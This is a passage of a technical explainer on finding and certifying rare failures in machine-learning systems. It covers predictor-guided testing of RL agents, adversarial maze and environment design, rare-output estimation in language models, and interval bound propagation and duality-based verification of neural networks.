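where g depends on how dangerous the start is and h on how unreliable the agent is (θ is the description of the agent). If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may estimate h badly for the final agent, since that agent hardly ever fails. This does not matter, because multiplying every value of f by the same number changes neither which start ranks highest nor the proportions in which importance sampling draws the starts. The predictor only needs to get the relative danger of different starts right.

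The driving predictor was a small network with four layers of 32 units. For the humanoid, where failures were scarcer, Uesato and colleagues used a method that compares a new start with the 32 most similar ones in the training records. If w₁ to w₃₂ are the similarities, the predicted failure probability is

(b + the sum of the w's that belong to failures) / (2b + the sum of all the w's),

where b is a small learned number. When a start resembles nothing in the records, every w is close to zero and the formula gives a value near ½, which is very high for an agent that almost never falls. As a result, the tester is likely to examine unfamiliar starts instead of overlooking them.

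The researchers trained the predictors only on the last 150,000 episodes of the driving agent's training and the last 200,000 of the humanoid's. They chose the predictors' settings using training records alone, because someone testing a real system could not tune the method on failures nobody had found yet.

### The driving and humanoid experiments

In the driving task, the agent raced a car in the simulator TORCS. Each start was a track shape described by twelve numbers, and the agent failed if the car hit a wall. The humanoid task used the physics simulator MuJoCo and a body with 21 degrees of freedom. Each start was a standing pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. To make sure every pose was survivable, Uesato and colleagues took the poses from successful runs of another trained agent.

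They also reduced the driving agent's failure rate about 20-fold by training it on tracks with sharper turns, and the humanoid's about 4-fold by showing it demonstrations from another agent. When searching for the humanoid's failures, they tested the version of each agent that their own method identified as most reliable.

The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each cell shows the lowest, median and highest value across five agents.

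| | Predictor-guided search | Random testing | Times fewer episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3 / 5 / 11 | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 65 / 198 / 250 |
| Humanoid | 19 / 33 / 56 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 | 2,100 / 3,100 / 3,800 |

The savings in time were smaller, because the predictor also takes time to train. For the median driving agent, random testing took 2.7 hours to find a failure. Guided search took 1.1 minutes, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor, so it was 27 times faster overall. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours and guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which made guided search 61 times faster. With a real robot, the number of episodes would matter more than the computing time, because every episode is slow and may break something.

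Uesato and colleagues also compared the search with a simpler method, which replays the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. For the median humanoid agent, replay needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to survive every start on the list, though it could still fall from others, so the tester had to switch to random testing. Replay found no failures in driving, because fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test distribution and none of those made the finished agent crash.

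The number of candidates screened before each run, n, mattered much less than having a predictor at all. With a tenth as many candidates as in the main experiment, the median search took 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid. With ten times as many, it was about twice as fast as in the main experiment. Screening more candidates means relying more heavily on the predictor, so this improvement suggests that the starts with the highest predicted risk were among the most dangerous.

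Estimating the failure rate took longer than finding a single failure, and the number of episodes fell by a smaller factor. Uesato and colleagues accepted an estimate if it was within a factor of three of the true value. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, an acceptable estimate could be anywhere from about once in 330,000 to once in 37,000. Reaching this accuracy 95% of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, a 14-fold reduction, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold one. They checked the estimates against 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

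They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only choose among them at random. With the predictor-guided estimates, they quickly identified the weak versions and selected one more than three times as reliable.

Choosing the last version would not have helped either. An agent's average score usually improves fairly steadily during training, but these agents' reliability went up and down. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to training on random episodes, which hardly ever include the failures an agent would need to learn to avoid. If they are right, more training of the same kind won't reliably remove rare failures.

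### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method depends on the finished agent failing in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues said that the method is insufficient if the two kinds of failure are nothing alike.

The assumption held well in the two simulators. The search results show that starts that were dangerous for earlier versions were also dangerous for the final agents. The risk estimates are stronger evidence, because a search succeeds if it finds any failure, whereas an accurate estimate must include every kind that contributes much to the total. The estimates did not vary widely, as they would have if the predictor had badly underrated some common type of failure, which would have given those failures very large weights.

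Still, the check covers only failures common enough to occur in the comparison runs. If the humanoid agent falls once in 110,000 episodes, 20 million episodes contain about 180 falls, so both methods could have missed a type of fall that happens once in 50 million. The "weaker" agents were also closely related to the final one, since the humanoid predictor learned from the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 training episodes. The results don't show what would happen if a late change to the training method removed the old failures and introduced new ones. Someone with only the finished agent and no training records could not use the method in this form.

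Uesato and colleagues were most concerned about a predictor that underestimates the risk in some dangerous region. Suppose it leads the tester to sample that region at a tenth of its natural rate. Most tests will then include no failures from the region, and their risk estimates will be too low. Occasionally a test will include one, which is weighted as ten failures, and the estimate will be too high. The estimates are still right on average, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get a falsely reassuring one.

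The researchers pointed to two features that reduce this danger. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities, and the humanoid predictor gives high failure probabilities for unfamiliar starting conditions. They also suggested running random tests alongside the guided ones. The developer uses the random tests' estimate if they find several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. This requires at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. But it offers little protection against a missed type of failure when failures are rare, because the random tests will probably find none and the developer will rely on the predictor anyway.

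The method also takes the natural distribution of starts as given. If real roads have sharper bends than the simulated tracks, the weights and the estimate will be wrong. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept their search within the distribution the agent had trained on (apart from the sharper driving tracks), so every failure they found could occur in ordinary use.

### Simple mazes that defeat a capable agent

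A companion study, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, searched for failures without using a predictor. It tested agents that must find a goal in a three-dimensional maze, seen from a first-person view. A program generates a new maze for each episode, and the agents had reached human-level performance on average.

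Ruderman and colleagues searched for the maze layout on which the agent's expected reward was lowest. They used a derivative-free optimisation method, which, like SPSA, needs only scores.

Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which the agent was likely to fail, so an average over random mazes did not reveal these cases. The search found mazes on which the agent failed nearly every time, as Kohli and colleagues illustrated in their 2019 post.

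The failure probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls from a failing maze. A person would find the goal in the simplified maze with little trouble, so difficulty does not explain the failures. One plausible explanation is that the maze generator rarely or never produces such open layouts, so the agents learned habits that suit crowded mazes. Ruderman and colleagues framed their study around whether biases in the distribution of training environments cause failures elsewhere.

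They also found that mazes that defeated one agent often defeated others, including agents with a significantly different network architecture. This suggests that the failures came at least partly from the shared task or training environment. It also lends some support to the assumption behind the failure probability predictor, that related agents fail in similar places. The maze search doesn't estimate risk, though, because it shows that such mazes exist but not how often an agent would encounter them.

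Both studies extended adversarial testing beyond small changes to pixels, which some researchers already considered too narrow. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop session in which Ruderman presented the maze study and Ian Goodfellow, one of the first researchers to study adversarial examples, urged the field to consider other kinds of attack. Failures are easier to identify with simulated agents because the simulator records whether the car has hit the wall, whereas a person has to decide what an image shows if an attacker may change it without limit.

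### From finding failures to training on them

The failures a search finds can also be used to train the agent. Everett, who had also worked on the maze study, tried this with Cobb and other colleagues in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They first trained a generative model on example race tracks, so that a short list of numbers could describe a whole track, and then searched over those numbers. One of their search methods, an evolution strategy, tests a batch of tracks, keeps those on which the agent scores worst, alters them slightly and tests again.

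The worst tracks had sharp corners, and the best were short and had none. Everett and colleagues applied the same search to a game where several agents gather resources, then retrained agents on a modified set of environments to improve their behaviour. Searching a compressed description is much easier than adjusting a track piece by piece, but it can only find tracks that the generative model can produce.

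Later researchers built the search into training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), one learned agent, the designer, builds mazes to train another. The designer is rewarded for regret, the difference between the best score anyone could get in a maze and the score the other agent gets. If it were rewarded simply for making the other agent fail, it could wall off the goal, which would teach that agent nothing. An impossible maze has zero regret because nobody can solve it. Since the best possible score is unknown, a third agent tries the same maze and its score is used as a substitute. The results depended heavily on how the designer was allowed to place walls. The mazes that agents solved had an average path length of about 2 steps under one method and about 15 under another.

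Other work varies the rules by which an environment responds to the agent's actions. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) introduced a procedure that repeatedly finds the worst set of rules for the current agent and uses it to guide the search for a more robust agent. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.) The procedure was competitive with the best existing methods on standard benchmarks.

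*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) linked the choice between average-case and worst-case training to a different kind of failure, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. If such situations are rare in training, the wrong goal barely lowers the agent's average score, so training that approximately maximises that score can leave the goal in place. The paper proved that this cannot happen when training approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments on small grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random environments, but they didn't always find the policy that the proof requires, so its guarantee doesn't fully extend to current methods.

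An agent's environment includes its opponents, so training an opponent against it can also reveal failures. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Adam Gleave said that he and his colleagues had stopped assuming an attacker can add noise to a robot's sensors, because anyone with that much control would have easier ways to break the robot. They instead trained a second agent that shared the victim's environment and could take only the same kinds of action. It could affect what the victim observed only through its own behaviour, yet it made the victim fail in surprising ways. Gleave and others later used this approach against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The opponents they trained were weak players themselves, but they beat KataGo in most games by exploiting failures that ordinary opponents had not exposed.

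### Rare outputs of language models

Kohli and colleagues compared adversarial testing to red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. DeepMind researchers later automated red teaming for language models. Estimating how often a language model misbehaves is a separate problem, similar to the one in the 2018 work on risk estimation.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of the problem on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They estimated how often a model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one, on inputs from a precisely defined distribution, when this happens too rarely for random sampling to detect. They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and weights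 the results to correct for the search, as in the driving and humanoid experiments. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs, then extends it to the rare case. Both approaches outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

Wu and Hilton were interested in such estimates partly because developers could use them in training. Adversarial training needs an input that causes the failure, so it cannot help when the search finds none. An estimated probability can be greater than zero even if nobody has found such an input, so a developer could train the model to reduce it. Wu and Hilton argued that this generalises adversarial training, but that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would need new estimation methods.

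Work on the problem continued in 2026 with *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which considered outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper also identified a possible source of error in one form of activation extrapolation. This method splits the model's internal values for each input into a part that lies in the direction favouring the rare token and a part that contains everything else. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the original inputs did.

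This gives the right answer only if the two parts vary independently. The method first rescales the values so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. A number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its own square, although it determines the square. When the model's internal values depend on each other in this way, the method counts combinations that no real input would produce, or gives too little weight to some that real inputs do produce, and taking more samples does not remove the error. Importance sampling with correct weights avoids this bias, but an estimate from limited samples can still be far too low if the search misses the inputs that matter.

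## How does interval bound propagation train a network with a guarantee?

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training works only against the attacks it runs. Certified training's main difficulty is computing time, because it needs a new bound for every image at every step.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a bound with about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues made it the group's main training method in 2018, but they did not invent it. Interval arithmetic dates from the 1950s, and by 2017 researchers had used it to verify trained networks. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev then used it for training, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) credits them with the first certifiably robust network trained on interval bounds. Mirman's group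 called the method the Box domain, which *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) notes is the same as IBP.

Gowal and colleagues kept interval bounds but changed the training procedure, and outperformed more elaborate methods in most of their tests. Earlier papers had concluded that good guarantees required tighter bounds than intervals can give, and Kohli and colleagues called the result "contrary to prior belief" in a March 2019 post.

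### Passing a box through the network

The images within ε of a photograph form a box, in which each pixel can take any value from ε below its original value to ε above it. IBP calculates a second box that contains every output the first layer can produce from those images, then a third box for the next layer's outputs, and so on through the last layer.

Each box has a centre μ, the midpoint of the limits for each unit, and a radius r, half the distance between them. If a layer computes Wx + b, where W is its table of weights and b a list of constants, the new centre and radius are

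μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r.

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Increasing an input raises the unit's value if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In the worst case, every input pushes the unit the same way, so the sizes of their contributions add up. The unit's limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so its lowest output comes from its lowest input and its highest output from its highest input. IBP therefore applies the ReLU to both limits. The same rule works for any other function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

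In this example, a layer has two inputs and two units, followed by a ReLU. The input is (0.6, 0.4), ε is 0.1, W is [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and b is (0, −0.5). The specification requires the output of unit 1 minus the output of unit 2 to stay below 0.

1. The inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. The centre is (0.6, 0.4) and the radius is (0.1, 0.1).
2. The new centre is (0.6 − 0.4, 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5) = (0.2, 0.5). The new radius is (0.1 + 0.1, 0.1 + 0.1) = (0.2, 0.2).
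3. The units therefore lie in [0, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.7]. Neither interval goes below zero, so the ReLU changes nothing.
4. Unit 1 minus unit 2 is at most 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1.

The bound is above zero, so IBP cannot certify the specification. But the specification is true. Since the ReLU changes nothing here, the difference between the units is

(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2x₂,

and x₂ is at least 0.3, so the difference never exceeds −0.1.

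The error arises because the intervals contain no information about how the units depend on each other. Unit 1 reaches 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7, and unit 2 drops to 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.5. No input produces both values, but the box includes that combination. In a deep network the errors accumulate, because each layer starts from a box that is already too large.

Gowal and colleagues removed one source of this error by merging the last layer with the specification. A classifier usually ends with a linear layer that has no ReLU after it, and the specification cᵀz + d ≤ 0 is also a weighted sum of the scores. Together they form a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, with weights Wᵀc and constant cᵀb + d. If the layer in the example were the last one, without the ReLU, the x₁ terms would cancel before IBP calculated any limits. This would leave 0.5 − 2x₂, and the bound would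 be exactly −0.1. Earlier layers can't be merged this way because a ReLU separates them from the specification.

### The loss and its schedule

To turn the bounds into a training signal, Gowal and colleagues built a list of worst-case scores for each image, using the lower limit for the correct category and the upper limit for every other category. Usually no single image within the radius produces all these scores together, but if the correct category still has the highest score, the network provably classifies every image within the radius correctly.

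The training loss is

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y),

where z is the ordinary list of scores, ẑ is the worst-case list and y is the correct category. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the network gives the correct category a high probability. The number κ sets how much weight the ordinary loss receives.

Suppose the two units above are the scores of a two-category classifier and the second category is correct. The ordinary scores are (0.2, 0.5), for a loss of 0.55. The worst-case scores are (0.4, 0.3), for a loss of 0.74. With κ at ½, the total is 0.65. All the steps that lead from the weights to this number are simple arithmetic with usable slopes, so training can adjust the weights to reduce the worst-case part just as it reduces the ordinary part. (When the last layer is merged with the specification, IBP bounds the differences between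 scores instead of the scores. Cross-entropy depends only on those differences, so the formula still works.)

Gowal and colleagues introduced the worst-case term gradually. κ started at 1, which is ordinary training, and fell steadily to ½ or 0, whichever worked better, while ε rose from 0 to its target. On CIFAR-10 this took 5,000 steps of ordinary training, 50,000 steps of gradual change and 45,000 steps at the final settings. They usually set the target above the radius they intended to test, by 10% on CIFAR-10. The digit classifier that did best at ε = 0.3 was trained with a target of 0.4.

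Shi and colleagues later explained why the gradual increase in ε matters. In a network with random initial weights, the average width of the intervals changes from one layer to the next by a factor of

(n/2) × the average size of a weight,

where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The ½ appears because a ReLU removes half the width on average. With a common way of choosing the initial weights, the factor is √n/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. These factors multiply, so at full ε an untrained network has enormous intervals, and the worst-case loss gives training little to work with. A tiny ε keeps the intervals narrow while the weights adapt.

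Choosing κ means trading accuracy on unaltered images against guaranteed accuracy. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. When κ ended at ½, the network misclassified 49.01% of unaltered images and had a verified error of 72.68%. When κ ended at 0, verified error fell only to 70.81%, while the error on unaltered images rose to 58.43%.

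### Training makes the loose bound tight

IBP is a poor verifier for most ordinary networks. The 2018 paper's central finding is that training can adapt a network until the IBP bound is nearly exact.

A small change to the example, with W now [[0, −1], [0, 1]] and b now (0.6, 0.1), shows how this is possible. The outputs for the original input are still 0.2 and 0.5, and the difference between the units is still 0.5 − 2x₂ throughout the box. But neither unit now uses x₁, so the intervals shrink to [0.1, 0.3] and [0.4, 0.6]. IBP gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is the true maximum. Both versions satisfy the specification by the same margin, but IBP can prove that only the second does. Because the second version has a lower worst-case loss, training moves the network towards it.

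Gowal and colleagues densely sampled the possible outputs of a small network with two inputs and three hidden layers, then drew the IBP box around them. At first the box was far larger than the region of real outputs, but it tightened around that region as training went on.

For the image classifiers, the researchers compared IBP with an exact method, mixed-integer programming, which represents each undecided ReLU with an on-or-off variable. The solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error, so the right-hand column below may slightly overstate the true error rate. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

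| Data | ε | Verified error, IBP alone | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the solver certified only 16 more images out of 10,000 than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it certified about 590 images that IBP missed. A plausible reason is that loose intervals add less to the training loss when the radius is small, so training does less to tighten them.

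Training with IBP makes a network easier to verify with IBP, but not necessarily with other methods. Zhang and colleagues tested a four-layer, IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with CROWN, which bounds each ReLU between straight lines and is usually much tighter than IBP. The verified error was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN. One cause is that CROWN's lower line can drop below zero, although a ReLU's output never does, whereas IBP always keeps the lower bound at zero or above. Results like this are why Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver to compare training methods, since each network would otherwise look best under the verifier used to train it.

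The adaptation also restricts what the network can compute. The modified example no longer uses one of its two inputs, which a real classifier might need. Shi and colleagues found that training also tends to switch ReLU units off permanently, because a unit whose upper limit is zero or less before the ReLU always outputs zero, so its interval has no width. Gowal and colleagues noticed that the first-layer filters of their networks contained mostly values near zero, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can do. Larger networks help to compensate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, verified error was 72.93% for their small network, 72.33% for the medium one and 67.96% for the large one.

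### Results on small images

On MNIST the gains over earlier work were large. Verified error fell from 3.67% to 2.23% at ε = 0.1 and from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3. The network tested at ε = 0.3 misclassified 1.66% of unaltered digits, compared with 0.65% for ordinary training, so training for the guarantee reduced normal accuracy only slightly on this task.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. The table compares four kinds of training. It uses published figures for adversarial training at 8/255 and for the method of Eric Wong and colleagues, which uses a straight-line relaxation. A dash means the paper gave no figure or no useful proof was possible in the time allowed.

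| Training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2/255 | 16.66% | 87.24% | – |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
| Wong and colleagues | 2/255 | 31.72% | – | 46.11% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 16.66% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | – |
| Wong and colleagues | 8/255 | 71.33% | – | 78.22% |
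| IBP | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

At a radius of 8/255, IBP cut the best comparable verified error by about ten points. The advance over the same DeepMind group's own work was probably smaller, because an earlier method of theirs had reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255. PGD attacks succeeded on 65.23% of the images and the proofs covered all but 67.96%, so the true error rate under attack lies between those two figures.

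But the IBP network misclassified half of the unaltered images. Under a lighter attack of 20 PGD steps, the large IBP network had an error of 60.1%, compared with the best published figure of 52.96% for adversarial training. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have had to accept much lower accuracy on unaltered images and somewhat less resistance to known attacks.

Each proof also covers only one image and one radius. When a system is in use and a new image has no label, IBP can still show that no change within ε alters the network's answer, but it cannot show that the answer is right.

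The exception to IBP's lead over Wong and colleagues was CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, where their method had a verified error of 46.11% against 49.98% for IBP. IBP came that close only with Gowal and colleagues' large network. With the medium network, which matched one in Wong and colleagues' paper, IBP had a verified error of 54.78% against 46.59% for their method. Gowal and colleagues said that in their experience Wong and colleagues' method works better at small radii, but when they retrained it themselves at this radius, they got 49.96%, almost the same as IBP. On SVHN, the group's earlier method was also marginally ahead of IBP, with 37.56% against 37.60%.

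### Speed, and which changes mattered

IBP's main practical advantage was speed, which allowed the group to train bigger networks and try more settings. For the small MNIST network on a single graphics processor, one pass through the training data took:

- 1.5 seconds with ordinary training;
- 3.5 seconds with IBP;
- 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, using seven PGD steps;
- 2 minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues, even with an approximation that makes it faster.

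Each training step was fast, but the whole run still took a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 networks needed 3,200 passes through the data on 32 of Google's specialised processors. A shorter run of 350 passes, with smaller batches, reached 71.70% verified error at 8/255.

Gowal and colleagues also tested which of their changes produced the results. They used MNIST at ε = 0.4, a radius large enough to be difficult for the method, and trained each version ten times. The baseline already included the gradual increase in ε and used softplus, a smooth penalty that earlier certified training had applied to each score difference separately. The figures are median verified errors, calculated with IBP.

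| Version | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| With the last layer merged | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| With cross-entropy | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| With both | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

No network trained successfully without the gradual increase in ε. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which is what a network scores on the MNIST test set by predicting "one" for every image. Cross-entropy helped at every network size. Merging the last layer helped mostly the small network, and the larger ones gained almost nothing from it when they already used cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues thought that networks with more capacity can adapt to make the bounds tight without the merging.

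### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

The largest experiment used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with the photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, nearly eight times as many as the large CIFAR-10 network, and ε was 1/255. An exact solver would have been too slow, so the verified error comes from IBP alone.

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Verified error |
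|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100% | – |
| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

IBP certified 6.13% of the ImageNet test images. A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but has an error of 99.9%, so IBP certified about sixty times as many images as such a network would. Gowal and colleagues believed this was the first useful bound of its kind on ImageNet. The result shows that the calculation still works with a network of this size and a thousand categories.

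The result does not show that the network would be usable in practice. Its error on unaltered photographs rose from 48.84% to 84.04%, so it lost more than two-thirds of its correct answers to guarantee a few of the rest. The adversarially trained network classified 29.97% of images correctly under attack, more than the 15.96% the IBP network classified correctly with no attack. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that the figures were far below the accuracy of ordinary models. Loose bounds may explain part of the shortfall, since no exact solver checked this network, but better proofs could not have brought the verified error below 90.88%, the error rate already measured under PGD attack.

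### Did other groups get the same CIFAR-10 result?

The 2018 paper reported a verified error of 68.44% at 8/255, but reaching it required an additional adversarial training loss, based on PGD, that the published loss leaves out. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, reported this in a footnote after asking the original team. Without the additional loss, the error was 73.52%, or 72.91% with the exact solver. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same large network with IBP, they got verified errors between 70.81% and 72.68%, depending on κ, using the same kind of check as the 68.44% result.

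The guarantee still holds, because a proof about a finished network doesn't depend on how the network was trained. But the formula with κ gives 72.91%, which puts IBP about five points ahead of Wong and colleagues instead of the ten in the headline result.

Zhang and colleagues also disagreed with the original paper about how stable the method is. Gowal and colleagues had trained ten large MNIST networks and reported consistent results. Zhang and colleagues tried many architectures and found IBP sensitive to its settings. They said that training often diverged on the worst-case loss alone, so they combined IBP with a tighter bound early in training. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) modified IBP in a different way, kept the original settings, and reported reaching comparable error rates sooner and more steadily.

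Shi and colleagues, none of them at DeepMind, repeated plain IBP in 2021 with a similar seven-layer network and only 160 passes through the data. One of them, Huan Zhang, had led the 2019 study, partly during an internship at DeepMind. The team also tried adding batch normalisation after every layer. This standard step rescales each layer's values, and in IBP training it helps keep units from switching off permanently. The table gives the results at 8/255, with verified error calculated by IBP.

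| Run | Passes through the data | Error on unaltered images | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, with the PGD loss | 3,200 | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| Zhang and colleagues, plain IBP | 3,200 | 49.01% to 59.41% | 70.81% to 72.68% |
| Shi and colleagues, plain IBP | 160 | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Shi and colleagues, batch normalisation after every layer | 160 | 53.80% | 67.01% |

IBP could therefore reach the level of guarantee that DeepMind reported without the extra loss and in a twentieth of the passes. Shi and colleagues estimated that this cut computing time on one graphics processor from roughly 45 hours to 2.4. When they also chose the initial weights to keep the intervals from growing, and penalised wide intervals and unbalanced ReLUs early in training, the average verified error fell to 65.58%.

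Later tuning also reversed IBP's one clear loss to another method. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained the main certified methods under common conditions, got a verified error of 44.01% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, below the 46.11% with which Wong and colleagues had beaten it in 2018. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it got 6.20%, compared with the original 8.05%. In June 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrained the IBP configuration of Shi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 in a separate software library and found negligible differences from the published results. This is good evidence that the 2021 recipe can be reproduced, but it doesn't show the same for the original run, which used an extra loss that the 2018 formula omits.

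## How does duality tighten the bound?

In the two-unit example, IBP gave an upper bound of +0.1 where the true maximum is −0.1, because its boxes ignore how the units depend on each other. Earlier in 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues had published a method that accounts for some of this dependence using Lagrangian duality, a standard technique in optimisation. Their method became the basis of the group's work on verification.

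### A price on every equation

The method starts from the exact problem. For one layer with a ReLU and a specification with d = 0, it is to maximise

cᵀReLU(z), subject to z = Wx + b,

where x stays within the input box and z stays within limits that IBP has already calculated. The equation z = Wx + b makes the problem hard, because it ties every unit to every input. Dvijotham and colleagues removed it as a strict requirement and charged for breaking it instead. Each unit gets a number called a multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of mismatch between the two sides of its equation. If λ is the list of multipliers, the new problem is

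g(λ) = max [ cᵀReLU(z) + λᵀ(z − Wx − b) ],

where x and z may now vary independently within their limits.

For any λ, g(λ) is an upper bound on the true maximum, a property called weak duality. A real input produces values that satisfy z = Wx + b, so the added term is zero and the objective equals the true output. Since g(λ) is the maximum over all these real cases and some impossible ones, it can't be smaller than the true maximum.

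The new problem is also easy to solve. Once λ is fixed, no term contains more than one variable, and the maximum separates into

g(λ) = −λᵀb + Σⱼ max [cⱼReLU(zⱼ) + λⱼzⱼ] + Σᵢ max [−(Wᵀλ)ᵢxᵢ].

Each xᵢ goes to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. For each zⱼ, only the lower limit, the upper limit and zero (if it lies between them) need checking, because the function is made of straight pieces that meet at zero.

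In the example, c is (1, −1), the inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5], and the units lie in [0, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.7]. Different multipliers give these bounds:

| Multipliers λ | Upper bound g(λ) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +0.1 |
| (−0.75, 0.75) | −0.05 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.1 |
| (−2, 2) | +0.5 |

With zero multipliers, mismatch is not penalised and the result is the IBP bound. With λ = −c, the z terms cancel and leave 0.5 − 2x₂, whose maximum is −0.1. This is the exact answer and proves the property. The bound in the last row is loose but still valid.

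The next step is to find the multipliers that minimize g(λ). The function is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Its slope is the current mismatch, z − Wx − b. At λ = (0, 0), the best z is (0.4, 0.3) and every x is equally good. If x is the original input (0.6, 0.4), the layer outputs (0.2, 0.5), so the mismatch is (0.2, −0.2). A step of size 5 in the opposite direction takes λ straight to (−1, 1). Real networks need many smaller steps, but the search can stop after any of them and still have a valid bound. Here it could have stopped at a bound of −0.05, since any negative bound proves the property.

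A deeper network has two sets of multipliers per hidden layer, one for the weighted sums and one for the activation function. Dvijotham and colleagues also solved the one-variable problems for the sigmoid and tanh functions, and gave a related procedure for max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. The bound also depends on how tight the limits on the hidden units are. IBP supplies the initial limits, and the dual method can then tighten them by treating a hidden unit as the output.

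### The triangle relaxation

Researchers already knew how tight such a bound could be for ReLU networks from a linear-programming relaxation that Ruediger Ehlers published in 2017. It replaces the graph of each undecided ReLU, one whose input could be negative or positive, with a triangle.

Take a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1. The graph of its output y is flat at zero up to z = 0 and then rises to 1. A linear programme can't represent this bend exactly, so Ehlers's relaxation allows every point between the graph and the straight line that joins its ends:

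y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ (z + 1)/2.

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. If the limits on z were −0.1 and 0.1, the largest error would be only 0.05. This is why tight limits on the hidden units matter. When a unit is certainly on or off, there is no error.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with the same limits on the units, the best dual bound equals the bound from this linear programme. The dual method may therefore reach that bound faster, but it can't produce a tighter one.

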